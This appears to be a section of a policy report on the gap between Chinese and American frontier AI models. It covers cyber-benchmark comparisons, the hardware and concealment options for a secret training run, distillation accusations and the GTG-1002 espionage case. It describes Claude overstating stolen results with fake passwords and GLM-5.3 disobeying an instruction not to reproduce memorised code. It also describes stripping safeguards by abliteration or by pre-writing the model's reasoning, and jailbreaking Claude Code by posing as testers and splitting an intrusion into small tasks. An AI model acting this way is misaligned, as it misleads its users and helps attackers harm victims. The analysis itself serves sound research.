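CAISI (2026) then tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same model on cyber tasks only. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives NIST's estimate of the cyber gap for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

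| Chinese model | Tester | Field | Comparable American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 (spring 2026) | CAISI | five fields combined | GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | cyber | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
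| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | NIST, in The Straits Times | cyber | none named | about 4 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap for GLM-5.3 comes from its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. So the gap in general capabilities in 2026 was about six to eight months, and the gap in cyber was often smaller.

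The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda, which is a fair concern about a government body that tests a rival country's products. But UK AISI matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model on short cyber tasks. This is only partly reassuring, because the two institutes work together.

CAISI saw the gap widening when it tested DeepSeek V4, but UK AISI found that it had narrowed in cyber, from 6–10 months for the open-weight models of early and mid-2025 to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2. Both may be right, since they tested different models in different fields. The gap also depends on which side released a model last.

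CAISI also places models on a scale of ability, because a gap in months doesn't show how much better the leading models are. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together. A 400-point lead on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves half of the tasks at some level of difficulty (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points above it would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve about 91 percent. On harder tasks, where the weaker model solves one in ten, the stronger one would solve slightly more than half.

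In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

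The second test simulated an attack on a company network with about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so success does not mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended company.

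The cyber gap looked larger by July partly because in April two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the biggest jumps UK AISI had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on short tasks, but the model it matched dated from before those jumps.

### Zhipu's exploits and the House report

The two chairmen seem to contradict all this in their foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report. They write that an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model able to build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. They conclude that the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind "no longer holds" in cybersecurity and other areas critical to national security.

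*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reports a developer's own tests comparing Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. The paper doesn't name the developer, but it is evidently Anthropic. Tom's Hardware gives the scores in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 runs and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On an internal Anthropic test of a similar skill, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 percent. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero.

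Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has called for more AI regulation, so it has reasons to describe an open Chinese model as dangerous. But a company does not usually benefit from announcing that a free product nearly matches its own. NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, which supports Anthropic's general finding.

The two claims are easier to reconcile once the release dates are taken into account. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. A Chinese model that matched Mythos Preview in August was therefore about four months behind, which is also NIST's estimate. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5, which scored 78.0 percent on ExploitBench against 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, according to Zhipu's own figures in KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.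 (These percentages are much higher than Anthropic's, probably because they include credit for partial progress.)

Even within cyber, the gap varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes between finding a flaw in software and developing an exploit for it. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at finding flaws, with 84.5 percent against 83.8 percent on the CyberGym benchmark. A headline about Chinese parity in "cyber" could therefore be right about finding flaws but not about exploiting them.

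The security firm Irregular tested models on longer attacks. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the firm's best recorded result for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10, though in a different set of tests. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 reached correct answers by repeatedly reproducing code from memory after being told not to. This is a good reason to give more weight to held-out tests, where memory helps less.

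A model can advance faster in one field than in others because of how developers train it. They first train a base model on a huge amount of text, then improve it through post-training, for example by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Cyber tasks suit this method because a computer can check automatically whether an exploit worked. Zhipu attributes all of *GLM-5.3*'s gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training and says the base model did not change. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks, and the company wrote that cyber skills had developed "faster than we expected".

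The chairmen are therefore right that six months overstated the lag in cyber in September 2026, but the evidence suggests that Chinese models were still around four months behind the best American ones. The larger change was in who could use such a model. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, while anyone, including the PLA, can download GLM-5.3.

### The chips and power for one large run

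These tests cover only models that outsiders can use. The most obvious other way to judge an unreleased model is by the hardware its training would require.

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Suppose a secret programme wanted to do a run of the same size using chips that each perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from other chips, so assume they do useful work at 40 percent of their capacity.

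1. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.
2. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 3.46 × 10²¹.
3. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by that number gives about 145,000 chips.
4. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, they draw about 217 megawatts.

This is an illustration and not an estimate of any known Chinese project. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions.

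In April 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips, performs about 300 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses about 560 kilowatts. That comes to 0.78 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and nearly 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

| Scenario | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Base case, 100 days | 145,000 | 217 MW |
| Base case, 200 days | 72,000 | 109 MW |
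| Huawei 910C, 100 days, 40% use | 185,000 | 270 MW |
| Huawei 910C, 100 days, 30% use | 247,000 | 360 MW |
| One-tenth of the operations, base-case chips, 100 days | 14,500 | 22 MW |

The 30 percent case allows for Huawei's software being less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei chips suggests that a run on this many chips may also keep breaking down.

Estimates of how many such chips China has vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The Huawei run at 40 percent use would have needed more than nine-tenths of that number. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, of which the run would need a little under a third. Chinese companies also have Nvidia chips, some bought legally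 and some smuggled, so the country as a whole very probably has enough hardware for a run on the scale of Grok 4. Getting so many good chips into one project would be harder, because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba want them too.

Few known sites in China could have hosted such a run a couple of years ago. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, opened an AI data centre in Hohhot in 2024 with a stated capacity of 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The base case would need about 22 data centres of that capacity. Chinese companies have added a lot of computing capacity since then, so this comparison is already out of date.

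A government content to be a year or so behind the frontier would need far less hardware for a secret programme than one that wanted to lead. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the base of its R1 model and a strong model for its time, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in about two months. At 1.5 kilowatts each, those chips would draw only about 3 megawatts. The chip count leaves out experiments before the final run, and some American officials doubt DeepSeek's account in general.

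### What satellites, sales and hiring can reveal

A new data centre on the scale of the base case would be hard to hide from a satellite. It needs large halls, rows of cooling equipment, a substation and high-voltage lines, and builders work on it in the open for a year or more. Once it is running, it gives off nearly all of its 217 megawatts as heat. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, published thermal images showing more than 30 gas turbines running at xAI's data centre in Memphis, about twice as many as the company had sought permits for. A foreign intelligence service has better cameras, but it would have no permit applications to compare with its images of a secret Chinese site.

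It is easier to find a data centre in images than to tell what it is doing. The same halls could be training a model or serving chatbots to millions of people, and one customer's chips look like another's. Electricity use alone would not stand out, because China has many aluminium smelters, and one that makes 500,000 tonnes a year uses more than three times as much power as the base case.

Chip sales provide a second clue. Nvidia has records of its direct customers, and investigators can trace some smuggled chips through distributors and shell companies. The PLA tenders that name Nvidia chips are for only a dozen or two at a time, so they don't help identify a buyer of 100,000. Huawei's sales are much harder to trace from abroad because both the seller and the buyers are in China. An analyst might notice that Huawei's reported output exceeded what its known customers received, but output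 estimates are so uncertain that the chips for a whole training run could go undetected.

A frontier project also needs people who have trained models at this scale, and there aren't many of them. If several dozen left DeepSeek or Alibaba and stopped publishing, their former colleagues would notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed a similar silence in American journals, which had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. But AI researchers already change jobs often and publish less as their employers become more secretive, so silence from a few of them would be a weaker sign now.

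The easiest way to hide a training run would be to use existing data centres built for another purpose. The state could rent chips from a big cloud company or have the company train the model under a false project name. Satellite images would then show nothing new. But more people inside the company would know about the run, because engineers would have to reserve tens of thousands of chips and other customers would have to wait or go elsewhere. Chinese law could require the staff to keep quiet, but a foreign intelligence service might recruit one of them or break into their computers.

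The programme could also divide the training among several sites. Normally this works poorly, because the chips must exchange results after every small step and long-distance links are too slow. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a method called DiLoCo cut this communication about 500-fold, though on models far smaller than Grok 4. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the groups combine their changes and start again from a shared version. In the base case, ten sites would each need 14,500 chips and 22 megawatts, so each would look like an ordinary data centre. The programme would still have to obtain all 145,000 chips, and it would involve more people.

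Nobody has published evidence that the PLA runs a dedicated frontier-scale site. This absence is some evidence against a large new military data centre, since commercial satellites photograph China constantly and many analysts look for such sites. It is much weaker evidence against a training run inside a commercial cloud. An American agency might have better evidence that it has not published.

### Adapting a model leaves much less to find

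A military that starts from an open-weight model can skip most of this. Fine-tuning takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 100,000 training records, as in the case of ChatBIT, that comes to about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, assuming 1,000 tokens per record. A single chip from the base case would finish in five to six hours and use less electricity than many households use in a day.

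Running the largest open models takes more equipment. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's V4 Pro would fill the memory of twenty Nvidia H100s, leaving no room for computation. Engineers can compress the weights to half a byte each, and the model would then fit on sixteen, the number a PLA laboratory asked for in 2025. A few racks of this equipment fit in an ordinary server room.

Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap. Anthropic's researchers used a method called abliteration, in which an engineer finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.3 refused only 6 percent of harmful requests afterwards. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the computing cost of removing the safeguards at a few thousand dollars. Users could also bypass the safeguards without editing the weights, by writing the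 beginning of the model's reasoning for it. This worked in 92 percent of Anthropic's tests.

*GLM-5.3* suggests a more serious possibility, between a few hours of fine-tuning and training a whole new model. If Zhipu could more than double its exploitation results without training a new base model, a state body with skilled engineers might take the same public weights and continue the post-training on military or cyber tasks. Zhipu did not disclose how many chips it used, and the number may have been large. The work would be easier to spread out than training a base model, because separate sites can generate and check attempts independently. This seems the most plausible way for China to have a secret model better than the public ones, at least in a narrow field like cyber operations, and satellite images would be of little use in finding it.

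### Ox Alpha, the model nobody claimed

In August 2026 a strong model appeared with no known maker. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many AI models, listed Ox Alpha on 20 August and offered it free for a week. According to tbreak, a technology site, it accepted text, images and video and could take in about a million tokens at once. Patrick Collison, head of Stripe, the payments company that was buying OpenRouter, called it "very impressive".

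OpenRouter said that a third party had developed the model, was running it and wanted to remain anonymous during the preview. Most guesses pointed to China. On 25 August, Euronews wrote in the summary of *Mysterious, ultra-powerful AI system emerges as China closes in on the West* (2026) that the release had increased fears of China overtaking the United States.

People can investigate a model like this by asking it who made it, finding out when its knowledge ends, or comparing its style with that of known models. They can also send it unusual strings of text and check how many tokens it reports, because each family of models divides text into tokens in its own way. None of these methods is conclusive. A model trained on another model's outputs can give that model's name as its own, and a developer can reuse someone else's way of dividing text.

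An earlier case shows that people can correctly guess which country an anonymous model comes from but get the company wrong. On 11 March 2026 an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter. In tests by Reuters, it described itself as a Chinese model with training data up to May 2025, the same date that DeepSeek's chatbot gave. Many people took it for DeepSeek's next model, but about a week later the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi revealed that Hunter Alpha was an early version of its own MiMo-V2-Pro.

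The August reports establish less about Ox Alpha. They name no maker, and OpenRouter's statement confirms only that an outside provider built and operated the model. Even proof that the maker was Chinese would not have shown that the state was involved. A company has commercial reasons to release a model anonymously, since it gets honest reactions before a launch, avoids embarrassment if they are bad, and collects data. The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* notes that the unnamed provider kept users' prompts and the model's answers. A secret military programme would gain some of the same data, but it would have to let strangers worldwide test a model whose existence it was trying to hide.

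## What AI companies see on their own systems: distillation and state hacking through American models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can keep every prompt that people send to their closed models, as the unnamed company behind Ox Alpha could. Some users of the three American companies' models work for Chinese AI companies or, if Anthropic is right, for the Chinese state, so those companies' logs contain evidence that tenders and research papers do not. But the logs are private, and the public mostly sees the conclusions that the companies choose to publish.

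### What a log records and what a provider has to infer

When someone uses a closed model, the provider can record the prompt, the answer, the account, the time, and the internet address the request came from. It also knows how the customer paid. From these records, it can check whether hundreds of accounts share a payment method or send similar prompts at the same time.

A provider's logs do not show who employs a user. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, so Chinese users can turn to resellers, who send many customers' requests through their own accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed bulk collection of model outputs with unrelated customers' requests. To link such traffic to a laboratory, a provider needs other evidence, such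 as identifying data left in by mistake.

AI companies also have to infer the purpose of the traffic. A prompt that asks Claude to act as a careful data analyst looks harmless, but Anthropic becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. Other warning signs are accounts that work around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost at once, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An ordinary business's automated customer service might also run day and night, so a single sign doesn't prove much.

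Once the answers leave its servers, the provider cannot see whether anyone trains a model on them or whether that model improves. It also cannot detect people who train on answers published by others, as the PLA unit that distilled GPT-3.5 may have done.

### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

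| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, politically safe replies | request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, data analysis, operating tools and computers | metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, operating tools | metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

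Anthropic says that it identified all three laboratories with "high confidence" and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. The links to individual employees are the strongest part of its case, since they would be hard to explain by chance. But Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check whether the metadata identified those people.

The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that somebody was managing the accounts centrally. It is less clear how much of the traffic was distillation, because American security agencies later said that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. That would also break Anthropic's rules, but engineers using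 Claude to fix code aren't necessarily collecting training data. Anthropic says the traffic differed from normal use but doesn't say how much of it might have been ordinary programming.

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. In some prompts, it had Claude grade answers against specified criteria, and a developer can use such grades to reward a model during training. In others, it asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. The reconstruction may not match how Claude reached the answer, but it can still teach another model to write out its reasoning.

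DeepSeek also asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its models to steer conversations away from such subjects. This is the closest the disclosure comes to showing a government interest. But any company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to follow the censorship rules, so the prompts suggest that DeepSeek was complying with those rules rather than following an official's order to query Claude.

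Anthropic told Fox News that it had no evidence that the Chinese government directly coordinated the campaigns, although the resellers operate openly in China. Anthropic also warns in its public post that foreign laboratories can feed distilled capabilities into military and surveillance systems, but it gives no example of the three companies passing anything on to the military.

Two competitors had made similar accusations on 12 February. Defense One (2026) reported that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China it had evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models, including by new, disguised methods. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI attributed this to DeepSeek employees who had got around its access restrictions. Google reported campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, and blamed both private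 companies and government-aligned actors.

### From the White House memo to the joint advisory

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April 2026, in a memo from Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, Kratsios wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* opens by saying he accused "China-backed actors". The phrases differ in meaning, because a company based in China can run such a campaign without the government's backing.

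Kratsios named no companies in the memo. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that he referred to information the government had, which readers could not check for themselves. Soon afterwards, the State Department named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable and asked American diplomats to raise the subject with their foreign counterparts, according to TechRadar. Anthropic had already accused the same three companies.

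On 8 September, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It added Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu to the three companies and listed the American models that each had allegedly used. The agencies wrote that the companies had done this "likely with Chinese government awareness".

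The agencies gave no source or level of confidence alongside their claim about awareness. If they used "likely" as American intelligence analysts are supposed to, they meant a probability of 55 to 80 percent. They did not say which part of the government knew, how much it knew or since when.

By September, the Chinese government certainly knew something about the collection of American models' output. Anthropic's accusations had been public for more than six months, and in July US Commerce Department officials had raised the issue with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu, according to a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. So the agencies presumably meant that the government knew earlier or in more detail. That would be more significant, but it would not show that the state directed the collection. The Next Web's *US intelligence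 advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the agencies' allegation as "awareness, not direction".

Reuters found no public sign of state direction either, after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In the government documents, officials encourage distillation in general because it makes AI cheaper for factories. In January 2026, for example, eight agencies included guidance supporting it in a manufacturing policy package. None of the documents contains an instruction to distil American models. That alone proves little, but one of Reuters' sources said Chinese developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, which they would have had little reason to ask if they were acting on the ministry's orders.

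The agencies' company-by-company lists are much more specific than Kratsios's memo, but they come without logs, account records or sample prompts. They may also rest partly on what the AI companies reported. Anthropic said in February that it had shared its findings with the government, and The Next Web's summary of the advisory mentions prompts that ask a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given, a technique Anthropic had described. The totals don't show whether the agencies had other evidence. They claim "billions of tokens" across "millions" of exchanges, and the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted would already come to 16 billion tokens at 1,000 tokens each. The NSA may well have its own intelligence on these campaigns, but an outside reader can't tell which parts of the advisory that intelligence confirms.

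### Models that did not exist yet

In the advisory's section on DeepSeek, the agencies say the company distilled twelve listed models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but several of those models had not been released by then.

| Period | Models on the agencies' list | DeepSeek's releases |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | V3 (26 December 2024) |
| January–March 2025 | Claude 3.7 (24 February) | R1 (20 January), V3 update (24 March) |
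| April–June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 (22 May) | R1 update (28 May) |
| July–September 2025 | Grok 4 (9 July), Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), GPT-5 (7 August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September) | V3.1 (21 August), V3.2 experimental version (29 September) |
| October–December 2025 | none | V3.2 (1 December) |

(The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI has not sold models under exactly those names, and the agencies probably meant GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini, and GPT-4.1 nano.)

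Grok 4 might count as a mid-2025 model, but Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 do not. Part of the problem goes away if "V3" includes later versions, because DeepSeek released V3.2 two months after Sonnet 4.5, which would have been enough time to use its answers. The agencies seem to use model names loosely elsewhere too. They write that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, although MiniMax released the first M2 about three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. They may have meant the later M2.1.

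But if "V3" includes V3.2, the campaign continued until at least the autumn of 2025, and "mid-2025" is wrong. The agencies may have written "mid" where they meant "late", or combined a list from one source with dates from another. The NSA's text is marked version 1.0, and no corrected version has turned up. The Next Web and Engadget reported the DeepSeek allegations without mentioning the possible dating error.

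The mistake matters for the claim that made headlines, that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost is "misleading" because it omits the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 paper on the original V3. Of the twelve models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini were available by then, so the others cannot have contributed to the original V3. The mistake doesn't rule out that DeepSeek used American models. The paper also says that the figure covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

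Moonshot's list names the same Google model twice, as "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana". It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could use without an OpenAI account. The lists are therefore better evidence of which companies the agencies suspect than of exactly which models those companies used.

### The replies, and who gains from the accusation

None of the six companies responded when reporters asked about the advisory. Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, and denied that the gains came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot could believe this and still have collected Claude's answers, because the denial only covers what made the model better. OpenAI has also linked people associated with Moonshot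 to an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning.

DeepSeek gave its most specific answer during peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which would contain text written by other AI models. This answer concerns the original R1, so it does not contradict Anthropic's account of later traffic.

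Liu Chang, the spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the advisory a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Chinese officials were less dismissive in the private talks in Chengdu. According to an American official, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

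Chinese officials are right that distillation is normal, and at least one American company has also used a competitor's model for it. According to OpenAI's account in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's output. Fortune (2026) also raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. The American companies' clearest complaint is that their terms of use forbid it, and creating accounts under false identities makes the breach more serious. It is less clear whether distillation is also theft of intellectual property under the law.

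The American companies have money at stake, because Chinese models are cheap or free and customers who believe the models are copies may be less willing to switch to them. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips. It argues that Chinese laboratories' progress is wrongly taken as evidence that the controls don't work, because much of that progress comes from American models. But if a Chinese company can make up for scarce chips by querying Claude, distillation is also a way around the controls. Anthropic replies that distilling at scale takes advanced chips too, which is true of training a model on Claude's answers but not of collecting them.

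It is still very likely that leading Chinese developers have distilled American models without permission. Several American competitors have reported this, and Reuters found published papers in which Chinese companies describe training on OpenAI's outputs. Alibaba researchers, for instance, wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. The numbers and the estimates of the benefit are less certain.

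### How much distillation helps

American officials make the strongest claims about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The three agencies go further and call it the "critical core" of the six companies' development, based on the size and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak, because the number of requests reflects a company's demand for the data but doesn't measure how much its model improved. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but said the company could not quantify them precisely.

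DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have added almost nothing to pre-training, but they could have mattered in post-training. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, they would come to roughly 150 million tokens. DeepSeek trained the base version of V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 100,000 times as much. Post-training needs far less data. DeepSeek used about 1.5 million examples to teach V3 to follow instructions, and 150,000 good ones would be a tenth of that. Even smaller sets can be worth collecting. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to make 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

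Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, made the same distinction between the two stages to VOA. He said efforts to block distillation would affect post-training, and therefore the smaller releases between flagship models, while the large base models depend on computing power. This fits the agencies' claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and government testers were already evaluating K3 in July. Moonshot therefore had only weeks to use Fable 5's answers, which is too short for a new base model but perhaps enough for some post-training.

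Zhipu may offer a better test, since its access to American models appears to have worsened. The company had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but missed that date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who told Reuters that the model was delayed partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. If that is right, Zhipu relied on American models' outputs enough that losing them helped delay its release. But this claim comes from one anonymous source, and a new American limit on overseas computing threatened further delays. Zhipu still released a smaller update, GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

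In August, Zhipu also credited post-training for all of GLM-5.3's progress. The agencies say that by mid-2026 Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the American models' answers may have contributed, alongside practice on automatically checked tasks. Only Zhipu knows how much each method added. To measure the benefit of distillation properly, it would have to train the same base model twice, with and without the American data, and compare the results on questions neither version had seen.

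Kratsios suggested in his memo that distilled models merely appear to match American ones "on select benchmarks", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was weaker than its maker had suggested, which is consistent with this. The gap could equally have arisen because DeepSeek chose favourable benchmarks, as companies that don't distil also do.

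American companies can make distillation less useful. In October 2026, Anthropic restricted changes to earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). The three agencies also advise companies to secretly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

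### GTG-1002: espionage through Claude

Anthropic has also accused the Chinese state itself of using Claude. In mid-September 2025 it detected a hacking campaign by a group it named GTG-1002, which it describes as Chinese state-sponsored. It published its findings two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins and did not name the victims.

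The hackers had built a system that split an intrusion into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude Code. They told Claude they worked for a cybersecurity company and were testing defences, and each task looked legitimate by itself. Claude looked for weaknesses, broke in, searched the stolen data and wrote up the results. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to an attack. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs used by security testers.

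Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The estimate covers only the activity that passed through Claude, because Anthropic could not see the rest. The hackers may have spent weeks building their system and planning operations elsewhere. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results.

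In its summary of the case, Anthropic says it has "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but the full 13-page report doesn't explain why. It gives no internet addresses or working hours for the hackers, and doesn't link them to a group already known to other investigators. Anthropic's disclosure about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax three months later did name the types of evidence it had used. Some details in the report do suggest espionage, though they are better evidence that a state was involved than that the state was China. The hackers had Claude sort stolen data by its intelligence value, and they seem to have passed access to other teams for longer operations, while criminals would be more likely to demand a ransom.

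Soon after publication, Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could use to check whether the same hackers had attacked them. He also thought the techniques were not new. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Anthropic of using dubious research to frighten politicians into regulating open models. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected the peak speed in its summary from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

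Anthropic had some reason to withhold details, since publishing them could help the hackers avoid detection next time. It also reported the case to the authorities and warned the affected organisations. A company that sells Claude to businesses doesn't obviously benefit from announcing that hackers used it to break into some of them. The campaign probably happened much as Anthropic describes, but outsiders can't verify its attribution to China.

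If the attribution is right, GTG-1002 is a case of a state using an American model, through accounts that Anthropic could close. "State-sponsored" covers contractors as well as officials, and Anthropic does not say whether the group worked for the PLA, the Ministry of State Security or someone else. It is surprising that government hackers would use a model run by an American company that could read every instruction. They may have found Claude better for this work than any Chinese model they could use at the time, which would be modest evidence that they had no secret equivalent. Since August 2026, they could have kept their instructions from Anthropic by using GLM-5.3 instead.

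## Reports that China obtained code, weights or restricted models

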